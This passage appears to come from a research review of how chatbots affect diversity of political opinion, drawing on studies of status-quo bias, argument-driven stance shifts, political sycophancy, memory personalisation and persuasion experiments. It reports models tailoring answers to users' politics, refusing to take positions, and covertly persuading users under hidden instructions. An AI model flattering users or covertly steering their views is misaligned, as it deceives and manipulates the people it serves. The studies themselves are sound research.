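$$\frac{0.70/0.30}{0.34/0.66} \approx 4.5$$

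The published figure is probably higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares like with like instead of pooling all the scenarios.

Asking a second chatbot wouldn't change the answer much, because the choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

The effect is large given how little a policy's existence reveals about its merits. Some caution about change is reasonable, since repealing a policy has drawbacks and someone presumably once had reasons for it, but the prompts didn't give those reasons. The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating, and they call their evidence on car purchases tentative.

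Users in a country that already has a policy would tend to hear from a chatbot that they should keep it, while users elsewhere would tend to hear that they should do without it. The same chatbot could then preserve differences of opinion between countries while making opinions within each country more alike.

### What the chatbot has just read

A chatbot that searches the web may find an article that argues for one side. Triedman and Shmatikov measured how much this matters, using 107 debates from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments for and against controversial proposals. They reworded each debate as a neutral choice between two positions and gave the models one of four kinds of reading matter:

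- no arguments at all
- arguments for one side only
- three arguments for one side and one for the other
- equal numbers of arguments for both sides

The researchers used six wordings of each question and ran every combination 15 times. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues. To save money, the researchers tested four others, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, only on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

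The answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku on whether to take down historic statues show how strong the effect can be.

| Arguments in the prompt | Answers in favour of taking statues down |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Only in favour | 100% |
| Three in favour, one against | 93% |
| One in favour, three against | about 41% |
| Only against | about 3% |

A single dissenting argument sometimes changed a model's stance greatly. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law known as Obamacare, it opposed the law every time, but when the researchers added one argument in favour, it did so only 6.7% of the time. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument moved their stance by more than 50%.

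Those examples are not typical, though, as the researchers' own measure of open-mindedness shows. For each mix of arguments $c$, it takes the distance between the share of "pro" answers, $p_c$, and the share without any arguments, $p_0$. It counts this distance only if the model changed sides:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{9}\sum_{c\,:\,\text{model changed sides}} w_c\,|p_c - p_0|$$

The weight $w_c$ is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 3 for a balanced one. A model that always sided with the majority of the arguments, and kept its original side when they were balanced, would score between 17 and 33, depending on how firm its original stance was. The five models scored between 5.2 and 7.1 on the full set of issues, and all nine scored between 5.7 and 10.6 on the ten most disputed issues. Models must therefore have kept their original side on many issues even when most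 of the arguments opposed it.

Occasionally, arguments had the opposite effect. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more favourable to a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against one.

Including arguments in the prompt also removed some of the caution that companies train into their models. Without them, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83% of the time and on reparations for slavery 74% of the time. It stopped refusing when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. Tests without web search could therefore overstate how often a model refuses when it has sources to read.

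Mostly the same arguments changed the different models' answers. The correlation between two models' responses to individual arguments was typically 0.72 if they came from the same family and 0.51 if they didn't, although Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses were almost uncorrelated with the rest. If several companies' chatbots retrieve the same few articles, their answers will tend to move the same way, which gives whoever writes or ranks those articles some influence over all of them. Users who search in different words may get different articles, but Triedman and Shmatikov didn't study this, because they put the arguments directly into the prompt.

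### How users' own views get into the question

People often reveal their opinions when they ask about a political subject. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) distinguishes three ways they do this: using a contested term, including a loaded premise or describing themselves. Someone who dislikes inheritance tax might call it a "death tax", ask why it punishes families, or mention owning a family farm. A user can also argue for a position. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur added such arguments to political prompts, and the models consistently changed their answers to match the arguments.

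How often people ask one-sided questions may depend on the software they use. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports two of the earliest experiments on this. In the first, 115 Americans researched universal health care, student debt or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. The researchers randomly gave each person a conventional search engine, a chatbot based on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents. Participants had to make at least three queries before writing a short essay.

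The researchers then labelled each query as favouring the participant's existing view, opposing it or neither, without knowing which system the person had used. They subtracted the percentage of opposing queries from the percentage of favourable ones. The difference was 1.5 percentage points for the search engine, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with links. People wrote to the chatbot in fuller sentences, which leave more room for opinions. One participant, for example, called American colleges overpriced and greedy before asking about debt forgiveness.

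People using the chatbots made only about 3.5 queries each, so the difference amounts to about half a query more, on average, for their own side than against it.

Search engine users may also have been selective later, when they chose which results to open. On average, they clicked on 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that didn't. The difference is 15% of the total, almost exactly the imbalance in the chatbot users' queries. The match may be a coincidence, since the two figures measure different behaviour, but the clicks suggest that a neutral query doesn't guarantee balanced reading.

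Neither kind of system noticeably changed people's opinions, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. The groups differed most clearly in their reactions to two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, search engine users agreed with the article that matched their view 0.80 points more than with the other. The gap was 1.79 points for chatbot users without links and 1.89 for those with them. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a form of polarisation, although it reflects reactions to particular articles rather than a change in position.

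In the second experiment, 148 new participants used a chatbot that either supported or opposed their existing view. The comparison group was the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbot in the first experiment.

| Measure | Chatbot agreed with the user | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot disagreed with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for the user's side minus queries against | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
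| Essay sentences for the user's side minus sentences against | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Movement towards the user's own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with the like-minded article (five-point scale) | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

People asked far more one-sided questions when the chatbot agreed with them. This suggests a loop in which a user's view shapes the question, the answer supports that view, and the next question is even more one-sided. The chatbot that disagreed didn't make people's questions significantly more balanced than the neutral one did, though it had some effect on their essays.

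The participants seem not to have noticed much of this, since on average they didn't rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. The opinion change of 0.27 points is weaker evidence because its difference from the neutral group just missed statistical significance ($p = 0.053$). The neutral group also came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two conditions.

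A chatbot can affect diversity of opinion by reinforcing what users already believe, even if it has no memory of past conversations and no profile of their politics. If supporters and opponents of a policy each ask for reasons for their view, the same impartial chatbot can give them opposite answers.

### Telling the chatbot who is asking

Researchers can also state the user's identity outright and leave the question unchanged. Cen and colleagues asked each of 573 election questions in 22 versions, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the project collected more than 16 million answers.

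The team converted the answers to embeddings and compared them by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity score described earlier. Answers to the same question under different identities were about 0.08 apart on average. The user's identity affected the answers of every model they examined to some extent. It affected Gemini 1.0 Pro most and GPT-4 generally least, while GPT-4o was especially sensitive to political labels.

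Some of that distance is noise, because the models' answers varied slightly from day to day even at a temperature of zero. The researchers therefore used factual questions about the election process as a rough baseline. Most models' answers varied more than this baseline when the question was about the candidates or required analysis of the election.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave different answers to Democrats and Republicans when asked why healthcare had been an important political issue before 2024. For a user who said they were a Democrat, the model began with the Democrats' aims of wider access and affordability, and put universal coverage first in its list of debates. For a user who said they were a Republican, it began with less government involvement, lower costs and more consumer choice, and later mentioned health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. Both answers covered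 many of the same disputes, and neither included a judgment about which side was right.

Cosine distance shows that an answer changed, but not whether it moved towards the user's side. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, and found that all of them changed what they said to fit the user's political leaning. This result doesn't show how large the changes were. One of the researchers suggested that users ask for more balanced answers, since there is no established technical solution.

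Many tests combine a user's identity and opinions, which are separate pieces of information. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that state only the user's identity with prompts that add a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion. When prompts gave only an identity, the models refused at most 4.7% of the questions, and usually far fewer. Telling a model about a user's politics therefore rarely makes it refuse to answer.

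When a prompt doesn't identify the user, the model may guess who is asking and slant its answer to suit them. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this affects political audits. They gave six models 30 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply, and asked each model both to answer and to predict which answer the questioner wanted to hear.

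If a model answers by default as though the user leans left, its answers should change little when a user claims to be a Democrat and more when a user claims to be a Republican. Consistent with this, Törnberg and Schimmel found that models became less liberal with conservative users. Part of the left-wing lean that audits report may therefore come from tailoring answers to a presumed left-leaning user. If so, an audit could overstate how liberal a model's answers are to users it can identify as conservative.

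Sarah Cen suggested to Kulp that developers should avoid personalised political answers and start with a fairly generic answer that the user can then explore through conversation. This would stop the model from guessing what a user wants before the user has said much. But it may only delay the problem, since models that held a position under direct questioning often gave it up in a debate.

### Tests in people's own accounts

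A chatbot is more likely to infer a user's politics gradually, from conversations about other things, than from a direct statement, because few people begin a question with "I am a Republican".

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested how long conversations with a user affect a model's answers. For two weeks, 38 people each used GPT-4.1 Mini in a single long chat, making an average of 90 queries. The researchers then gave these histories to GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 and asked for new responses, including political explanations, to see whether the answers reflected the user's viewpoint. The histories often made the models more sycophantic. The histories were real, but the researchers generated the final answers themselves, outside the products people normally use.

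*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), comes closer to ordinary use. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers didn't share this with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent a set of political questions through each person's own account.

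The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One was whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. Each person's account received every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory had been on.

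The repeated questions with memory off are essential, because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Suppose that repeated answers to one question have ratings that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Two of them will then differ by an average of

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\sigma$$

even if nothing in the prompt has changed. A researcher who asked once with memory and once without would find a difference of at least this size and might blame memory for all of it. CITP therefore measured how far answers with memory were from answers without it, and subtracted the distance between two answers without it.

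The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and was very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.001$). This shows that memory changed the slant of the answers, but not in which direction. The researchers also found that answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations ($p < 0.05$).

This effect is very small, about 0.08 points. If the shift is the same size for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question will get answers about 0.17 points apart. Suppose their own opinions are at −2 and 2 on the same scale, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the answer they read. If they read the same answer, the distance between their opinions shrinks from 4 points to 3.6. With personalised answers, it shrinks to about 3.62. Under the averaging rule, personalisation of this size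 would barely slow convergence, and it is far too small to drive people apart.

The judges also found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP found that answers with and without memory did not differ substantially in tone or sources, and concludes that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. Users would find the slant hard to notice, as they normally see only their own version.

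CITP describes the analysis as preliminary and says the numbers may change. The evidence for a shift towards the user's own party is weaker than the evidence that memory changes the answers at all. Participants also had to let an extension send questions from their accounts, though they could hide any part of an answer before sharing it. People willing to do this may have stored memories that reveal more or less about their politics than other people's do.

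The effect on some users could also be larger than the average. Someone who often discusses politics with ChatGPT reveals much more about their views than someone who uses it for recipes. If ChatGPT's memories revealed the politics of only a fifth of the participants, and its answers changed only for them, the shift in that group would be about half a standard deviation. CITP hasn't yet published results that would show whether this happened.

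### Why tests outside the product can mislead

Tests that tell the model a user's politics generally find clearer changes than CITP did. All 21 models in the Campinas study adapted to the user, and Claude's healthcare answers differed visibly after a single sentence about the user's party. CITP needed repeated answers from 160 ChatGPT accounts to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. The studies use different measures, so nobody can yet say how much larger the effect of a stated identity is.

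One likely reason for the difference is that a statement such as "I am a Democrat" appears right next to the question. The model may reasonably treat it as a request for an answer that suits a Democrat, because users seldom mention things they consider irrelevant. Stored memory is mostly about other matters, so the model may have to infer the user's party from a job, a hobby or an old question. ChatGPT's system prompt and its training on political balance may reduce the effect further.

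Most audits also reach models through a programming interface, which lets researchers send thousands of questions automatically. The results can differ from what users see for several reasons:

- The company's own system prompt may be missing. Cen and colleagues used one of their own, which told models to answer in 100 words or fewer.
- Web search may be missing or work differently. Cen and colleagues had to connect three of their models to Google themselves.
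- The interface normally supplies no memory of the user. Even with memory off, the ChatGPT product can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data, according to CITP.
- Researchers may choose settings that suit their analysis or budget. Cen and colleagues cut answers off after 128 tokens, so some of the healthcare answers stop in the middle of a sentence.

Cen and colleagues knew that testing the chatbots themselves would be more realistic, but most chatbots limited the number of questions, and it was hard at the time to remove the influence of past chats. They would have needed new accounts every day to keep one day's questions from affecting the next day's answers.

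These differences bias the results in different directions. An interface test with no information about the user misses personalisation, while one that states the user's party probably exaggerates it. In Convovo's test, two models appeared to consistently support opposite parties, but the test allowed only one kind of answer. When CITP asked ChatGPT itself for voting advice, the chatbot almost always avoided choosing. The two tests used different prompts and may have used different models, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the product.

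Interface tests are still better for finding out why an answer changes. Triedman and Shmatikov could add one argument and keep everything else the same, which an outsider can't do with the documents that a commercial chatbot retrieves. CITP could turn memory on and off, but it couldn't see how ChatGPT used that memory or change the company's instructions. Its comparison therefore misses any personalisation that remains when memory is off. It also leaves out the effect of users' own wording, because every participant's account sent questions that the researchers had written.

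## Experiments on what people think after talking to a chatbot

Under the averaging rule, the personalisation that CITP measured was too slight to push people's opinions apart. Experiments can show whether people respond as the rule assumes. Most researchers run them to learn whether chatbots can persuade people, so they report the change in the average rating. Few also report whether opinions ended up closer together or further apart.

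### Discussing policy with an ordinary chatbot

The most informative exception is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which measured the spread of opinions as well as the average, compared six models, and didn't tell any of them to persuade anyone. The study aimed to judge whether chatbots influence people in a healthy way, and it used the deliberative poll as its standard. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens about a set of proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

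Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls, held in the US between 2019 and 2023. The proposals cover 12 topics, of which six concern public policy, such as taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules, and six concern how chatbots should behave.

The experiment had 4,088 American participants. Each rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, then talked to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, usually for around ten minutes. The rest were the control group and talked to it about travel. Afterwards, everyone rated the proposals again.

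About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the public policy proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals, counting movement in either direction. The table compares the overall changes with those in the original polls.

| Measure | Deliberative polls | Chatbot discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, public policy | −0.13 | +0.11 |
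| Standard deviation, chatbot behaviour | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Partisan gap | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Average ratings tended to rise after the chatbot discussions for the proposals that had gained support in the polls, and this association was statistically significant for both sets of topics ($p = 0.02$ and $p = 0.01$). The control group showed no such pattern, so the association came from discussing the proposals and not merely from using a chatbot. This comparison is evidence about the direction in which chatbots moved the average person, but it doesn't measure diversity of opinion.

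The polls made opinions more alike, whereas the standard deviation of the ratings rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot discussions. The rise was consistent enough across proposals to be significant on its own ($p < 0.01$). But people may use the scale differently the second time they rate a proposal, whatever they did in between, which is why the experiment had a control group. The rise after the discussions did not differ significantly from the change in the control group ($p = 0.07$), so the experiment doesn't establish that chatbots make opinions more diverse.

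The result is better evidence that they didn't make opinions more alike. If the control group's standard deviation stayed the same, the estimated effect is about 0.1, and a p-value of 0.07 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.21. A fall as large as the one in the polls is well outside that range, as is the fall of 0.25 in the earlier example of the averaging rule, where everyone moved a tenth of the way towards the same answer.

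The partisan gap hardly changed either. It rose by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero ($p = 0.71$). The approximate confidence interval is −0.14 to 0.20, so a reduction like the 0.31 in the polls is again unlikely. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the rest.

If the increase in the standard deviation is real, most of the new disagreement must be among people who support the same party. For example, if the standard deviation rose from 2.5 to 2.6 while the gap between two equally large parties rose from 2.00 to 2.03, the total variance would rise by 0.51, but only 0.03 of that would come from the wider gap between the parties. Opinions would then be more diverse but hardly any more divided along party lines.

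Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains why the chatbots did not bring people together as the polls did, since a chatbot may be quicker than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear. They didn't test this explanation. A test would have to compare each of the chatbot's answers with the user's earlier opinion, then check whether people whose chatbot agreed with them most also moved furthest towards the extremes.

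The polls also differed from the chatbot discussions in ways unrelated to flattery. Everyone in a deliberative poll received the same briefing materials, and members of a group heard the same arguments from one another. Each chatbot user directed a private conversation, and people with opposing views may have asked different questions.

### Whether it matters which chatbot people use

Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable sign that the six models pushed people in different directions. Such differences could have preserved some diversity of opinion among users of different chatbots. When the models' effects were compared separately for each of the 12 topics, only US emissions targets showed a significant difference ($p = 0.01$), and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

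People rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 significantly lower than the others on most of these qualities. Evidently, people don't always change their minds more after talking to a chatbot they like.

However, the test could have missed modest differences in influence. With 12 topics and six models, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If the changes in their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two models' average effects on a proposal would have to differ by about 0.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment still makes it unlikely that any of these models pushed people strongly in its own direction.

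The result fits the persuasion test by Aldahoul and colleagues, in which conservative and liberal models had no detectable influence unless researchers told them to argue. Models given that instruction differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

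These are differences in skill, not in political direction. If rival campaigns used equally skilled models, their effects on average opinion might cancel out while still changing how far apart people's opinions are. If only one side had the best model, average opinion would move, but the effect on diversity would depend on whom the model talked to.

### The same push from different starting points

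A hypothetical chatbot argues for a policy and persuades only undecided people, who raise their rating of the policy from 5 out of 10 to 6. Supporters, who rate it 9, already agree, and opponents, who rate it 1, ignore the chatbot. Each population in the table has two groups of equal size.

| Population | Ratings before | Ratings after | Change in average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
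| Undecided people and supporters | 5 and 9 | 6 and 9 | +0.5 | 2.0 → 1.5 |
| Undecided people and opponents | 5 and 1 | 6 and 1 | +0.5 | 2.0 → 2.5 |
| Undecided people and supporters, all equally persuadable | 5 and 9 | 5.5 and 9.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 → 2.0 |

The average effect is half a point in all three populations, so reporting only the average would hide how the spread of opinion changes. Opinions become more alike in the first population, become less alike in the second, and stay equally varied in the third. The push narrows the spread when it moves people towards others who stay put, and widens it when it moves people away from them.

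Both effects appear in an early experiment with real voters. In 2024, while Joe Biden was still expected to be the Democratic candidate, Potter, Lai and colleagues asked 935 registered voters to divide 100 points between him and Donald Trump (*Hidden Persuaders*, 2024). Then 695 of them discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges, while the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. The researchers didn't ask the models to favour anyone, but all three tended to favour Biden, whichever candidate the voter preferred.

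| Initial preference | Voters | Points for Biden before | Points for Biden after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 312 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Neither | 66 | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Biden | 317 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Everyone who used a chatbot | 695 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

Biden's supporters didn't move on average, partly because 253 of the 317 had already given him all 100 points. Some said that the chatbot had strengthened their support, but the scale could not record any increase above 100. Trump's supporters moved slightly toward Biden, so the average gap between the two groups narrowed. The published counts of voters at each tenth of the scale imply that the standard deviation fell from about 43.0 to 42.5 points.

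This slight narrowing depends on the mix of voters. The gap between neutral voters and Biden's supporters shrank from 43.1 to 38.9 points, but the gap between neutral voters and Trump's supporters grew from 41.9 to 43.6. In a district with few Biden supporters, the same conversations could have left opinions more spread out.

A stronger political lean may make the second effect more likely. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three models, moved neutral voters the most, to 57.0 points, but moved Trump's supporters the least, from 6.8 to 7.6. One Trump supporter complained that listening to the AI had made Biden less appealing. Only about 22 neutral voters talked to each model, though, so the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

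Voters who used a chatbot shifted towards Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model, compared with those who only wrote down their thoughts. The narrowing of opinion hasn't been compared between the two groups. Some of it would probably happen without a chatbot, because voters at either end of the scale can only move inwards. The experiment also didn't show whether the models' political lean caused the shift towards Biden. Many voters learned new things about the candidates, which may have contributed. The models are now long out of date.

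Chatbots can increase diversity of opinion more directly by arguing opposite sides to different people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told a model to argue for the theory with some participants and against it with others. On average, belief rose substantially in the first group and fell substantially in the second.

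Because everyone started out unsure, these conversations moved people with similar views apart. Suppose people's belief on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 10, and a random half moved up by 12 points while the rest moved down by 12. The average would stay the same, but the standard deviation would rise to about 15.6. For this to happen in ordinary use, chatbots would have to take different sides with different users, for example by agreeing with each user's first hunch. The effect on false beliefs also depends on the model's restrictions. Costello and colleagues found that an instruction to use only accurate information greatly weakened the chatbot's case for the conspiracy theories, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for them.

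### Chatbots told to bring people to the middle

A company or public body could also deliberately use a chatbot to reduce disagreement. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested this in two trials with Americans.

The first trial, with 811 people, concerned US support for Ukraine. Participants chose a position from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), where 4 meant keeping support at its current level. They could then talk to GPT-4o for six minutes. In one group, the model was given the participant's opinion and instructed to persuade them to choose 4, using different arguments for people on each side. In the control group, it discussed Ukraine without trying to change anyone's mind.

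The persuasive chatbot reduced people's average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points more than the control chatbot did. It also reduced the gap between liberals and conservatives from 1.86 to 1.58 points, while the gap in the control group didn't change. A month later, about 70% of participants answered what looked like an unrelated survey, and the effect on distance from the midpoint was still significant. Most people in both groups hadn't changed their position, so the average reflects larger changes by a minority.

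Walter gave the control chatbot the unusual instruction to make participants "feel validated in their opinions" and more confident in them. The trial compared a moderating chatbot with a deliberately validating one, so part of the difference could come from the validation. But a six-minute chat with the validating chatbot didn't widen the gap between liberals and conservatives. This is weak evidence against sycophancy as an explanation for the wider spread in *DeliberationBench*. It isn't a direct test, because Walter's chatbot was meant to keep opinions where they were, while an ordinary sycophantic chatbot might give users reasons to adopt more extreme ones.

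In the second trial, Walter compared three ways of moving people towards the middle on immigration: a chatbot, another participant who could earn a one-dollar bonus for succeeding, and a written list of arguments. On average, all three groups ended up closer to the midpoint by roughly a tenth, although the change was not statistically significant in the group that talked to another participant. People enjoyed the chatbot most, but the three methods did not differ significantly in how far they moved people's views.

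The second trial is weaker evidence that any of the methods worked because, unlike the first, it had no control group without persuasion. In both trials, Walter excluded everyone who initially chose the midpoint, 4, so nobody could move outwards from it. People at 1 or 7 who changed their answers, even carelessly, could only move inwards. Some apparent moderation would therefore occur by chance, and the second trial can't separate it from the effect of persuasion.

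Excluding people at the midpoint also makes the effect look larger than it would be in the whole population. Before screening, the midpoint was the most common answer. If 30% of a population started at the midpoint and stayed there, an average reduction of 0.39 points among the others would be about 0.27 points overall.

Chatbots can evidently make users' opinions more alike when someone tells them each user's starting opinion and instructs them to move it toward the midpoint. With those instructions, persuading users is nearly the same as making their opinions converge. Ordinary chatbots have no such target, and the ones that Hewitt and colleagues tested did not make opinions more alike.

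### Influence on people who are doing something else

People in these experiments knew that they were discussing politics with a chatbot. An AI system can also influence opinion while it helps with another task. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) reports two experiments on autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone writes. The 2,582 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, and some received suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant were closer to its position.

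According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted participants' opinions by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and the shift occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Most participants didn't recognise the bias, and warnings about it made little difference.

The researchers describe attitudes as converging towards the AI's position, but that doesn't mean people's opinions became more alike. If everyone moved up by half a point, people would be closer to the AI but as far apart as before. Opinions would become more alike only if those who disagreed with the assistant moved further than those who already agreed. That is plausible, since people at the AI's end of the scale have little room to move, but the average shift doesn't show whether it happened.

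Participants in that study had to write about the issue, so every one of them encountered the subject that the AI was biased about. In everyday use, the opportunity may seldom arise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this matters. They built a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

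- The covert group used an assistant that secretly argued against their existing view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- The open-argument group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
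- The control group used the ordinary assistant throughout and had a final conversation about autumn.

The researchers chose basic income because many people haven't settled their views on it and it comes up easily in conversations about work or money. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Overall, the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

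| Measure of the effect | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations, three questions | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a payment of 1,500 dollars a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert campaign's effect was only just distinguishable from zero on the three questions combined. On the monthly payment it was indistinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The open conversation clearly worked, with an interval of 16.9 to 24.9 points.

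Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received the argument because they were in the covert group, and it was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Covert conversations also contained much less text about basic income, a median of 54 words compared with 212 in open ones, and it usually appeared in the middle of a discussion about something else.

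Timing may account for some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last read about basic income weeks earlier. The estimate for the covert campaign was larger, at 0.14, among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey. That comparison isn't fully random, because it depends on what people chose to discuss.

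Another of their tests suggests that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions to be either positive or balanced. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. As with autocomplete, a hidden slant had a clear effect once people were dealing with the subject.

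The chatbot argued against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents, so the headline figures don't measure a shift in public opinion towards or away from the policy. In the open conversations, supporters moved 0.42 standard deviations towards opposition, and opponents moved 0.22 towards support. This would narrow the gap between the two groups by about 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 0.9 points on the five-point scale. If the groups were equally large, average opinion would move only 0.10 standard deviations towards opposition.

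A company that wanted to promote basic income would presumably argue for it with everyone, and the effect on diversity of opinion would again depend on what its users already thought. The company might also lose some users. People in the covert group, whose assistant had argued against their views, rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it. This suggests that people may leave chatbots that contradict them, perhaps for ones that agree with them.

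Velez and colleagues tested one restrained instruction on one issue, and a company could have its model argue more forcefully or train it to be more persuasive. The researchers expect even smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views. Their findings still make it risky to predict changes in a population's opinions from a survey experiment in which everyone has to discuss the issue.

### When the chatbot changes its position too

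A user who argues back can change a chatbot's position, though persuasion experiments usually treat that position as fixed. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much the positions of both the user and the chatbot changed. They assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The other two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side. In one of these two groups, the model also received the person's background, general opinions and initial argument.

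Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants for their opinions again and asked the model to state its position in light of the conversation. The table shows how far the participants and the model moved on a five-point scale, regardless of direction.

| Group | Average movement by people | Average movement by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Read an opposing statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Debated with the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
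| Debated with the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

On average, the standard chatbot and its user started 3.46 points apart and finished 1.71 points apart. In 44 of the 84 conversations, the gap closed mainly because the model moved, and in 22 it closed mainly because the person did. The model typically became more neutral without switching sides. Participants noticed that it had moved closer to them but underestimated how much.

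The debates did not move people significantly further, in the statistical sense, than reading a statement did, but the study was small enough that they could have added nearly half a point to the movement or slightly reduced it. This result is compatible with the half-point effect of one open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, because their control group talked about autumn, whereas everyone in this study encountered arguments against their view. Walter's second trial also found no clear advantage for conversation over text.

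Movement regardless of direction also doesn't show that people came to agree with the chatbot, because someone who reacted against it and someone who accepted its argument would both add to the average. The researchers conclude that personalisation increased movement on both sides, but the increase for people was only 0.06 points. Six people swapped positions with the personalised chatbot and one with the standard version, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

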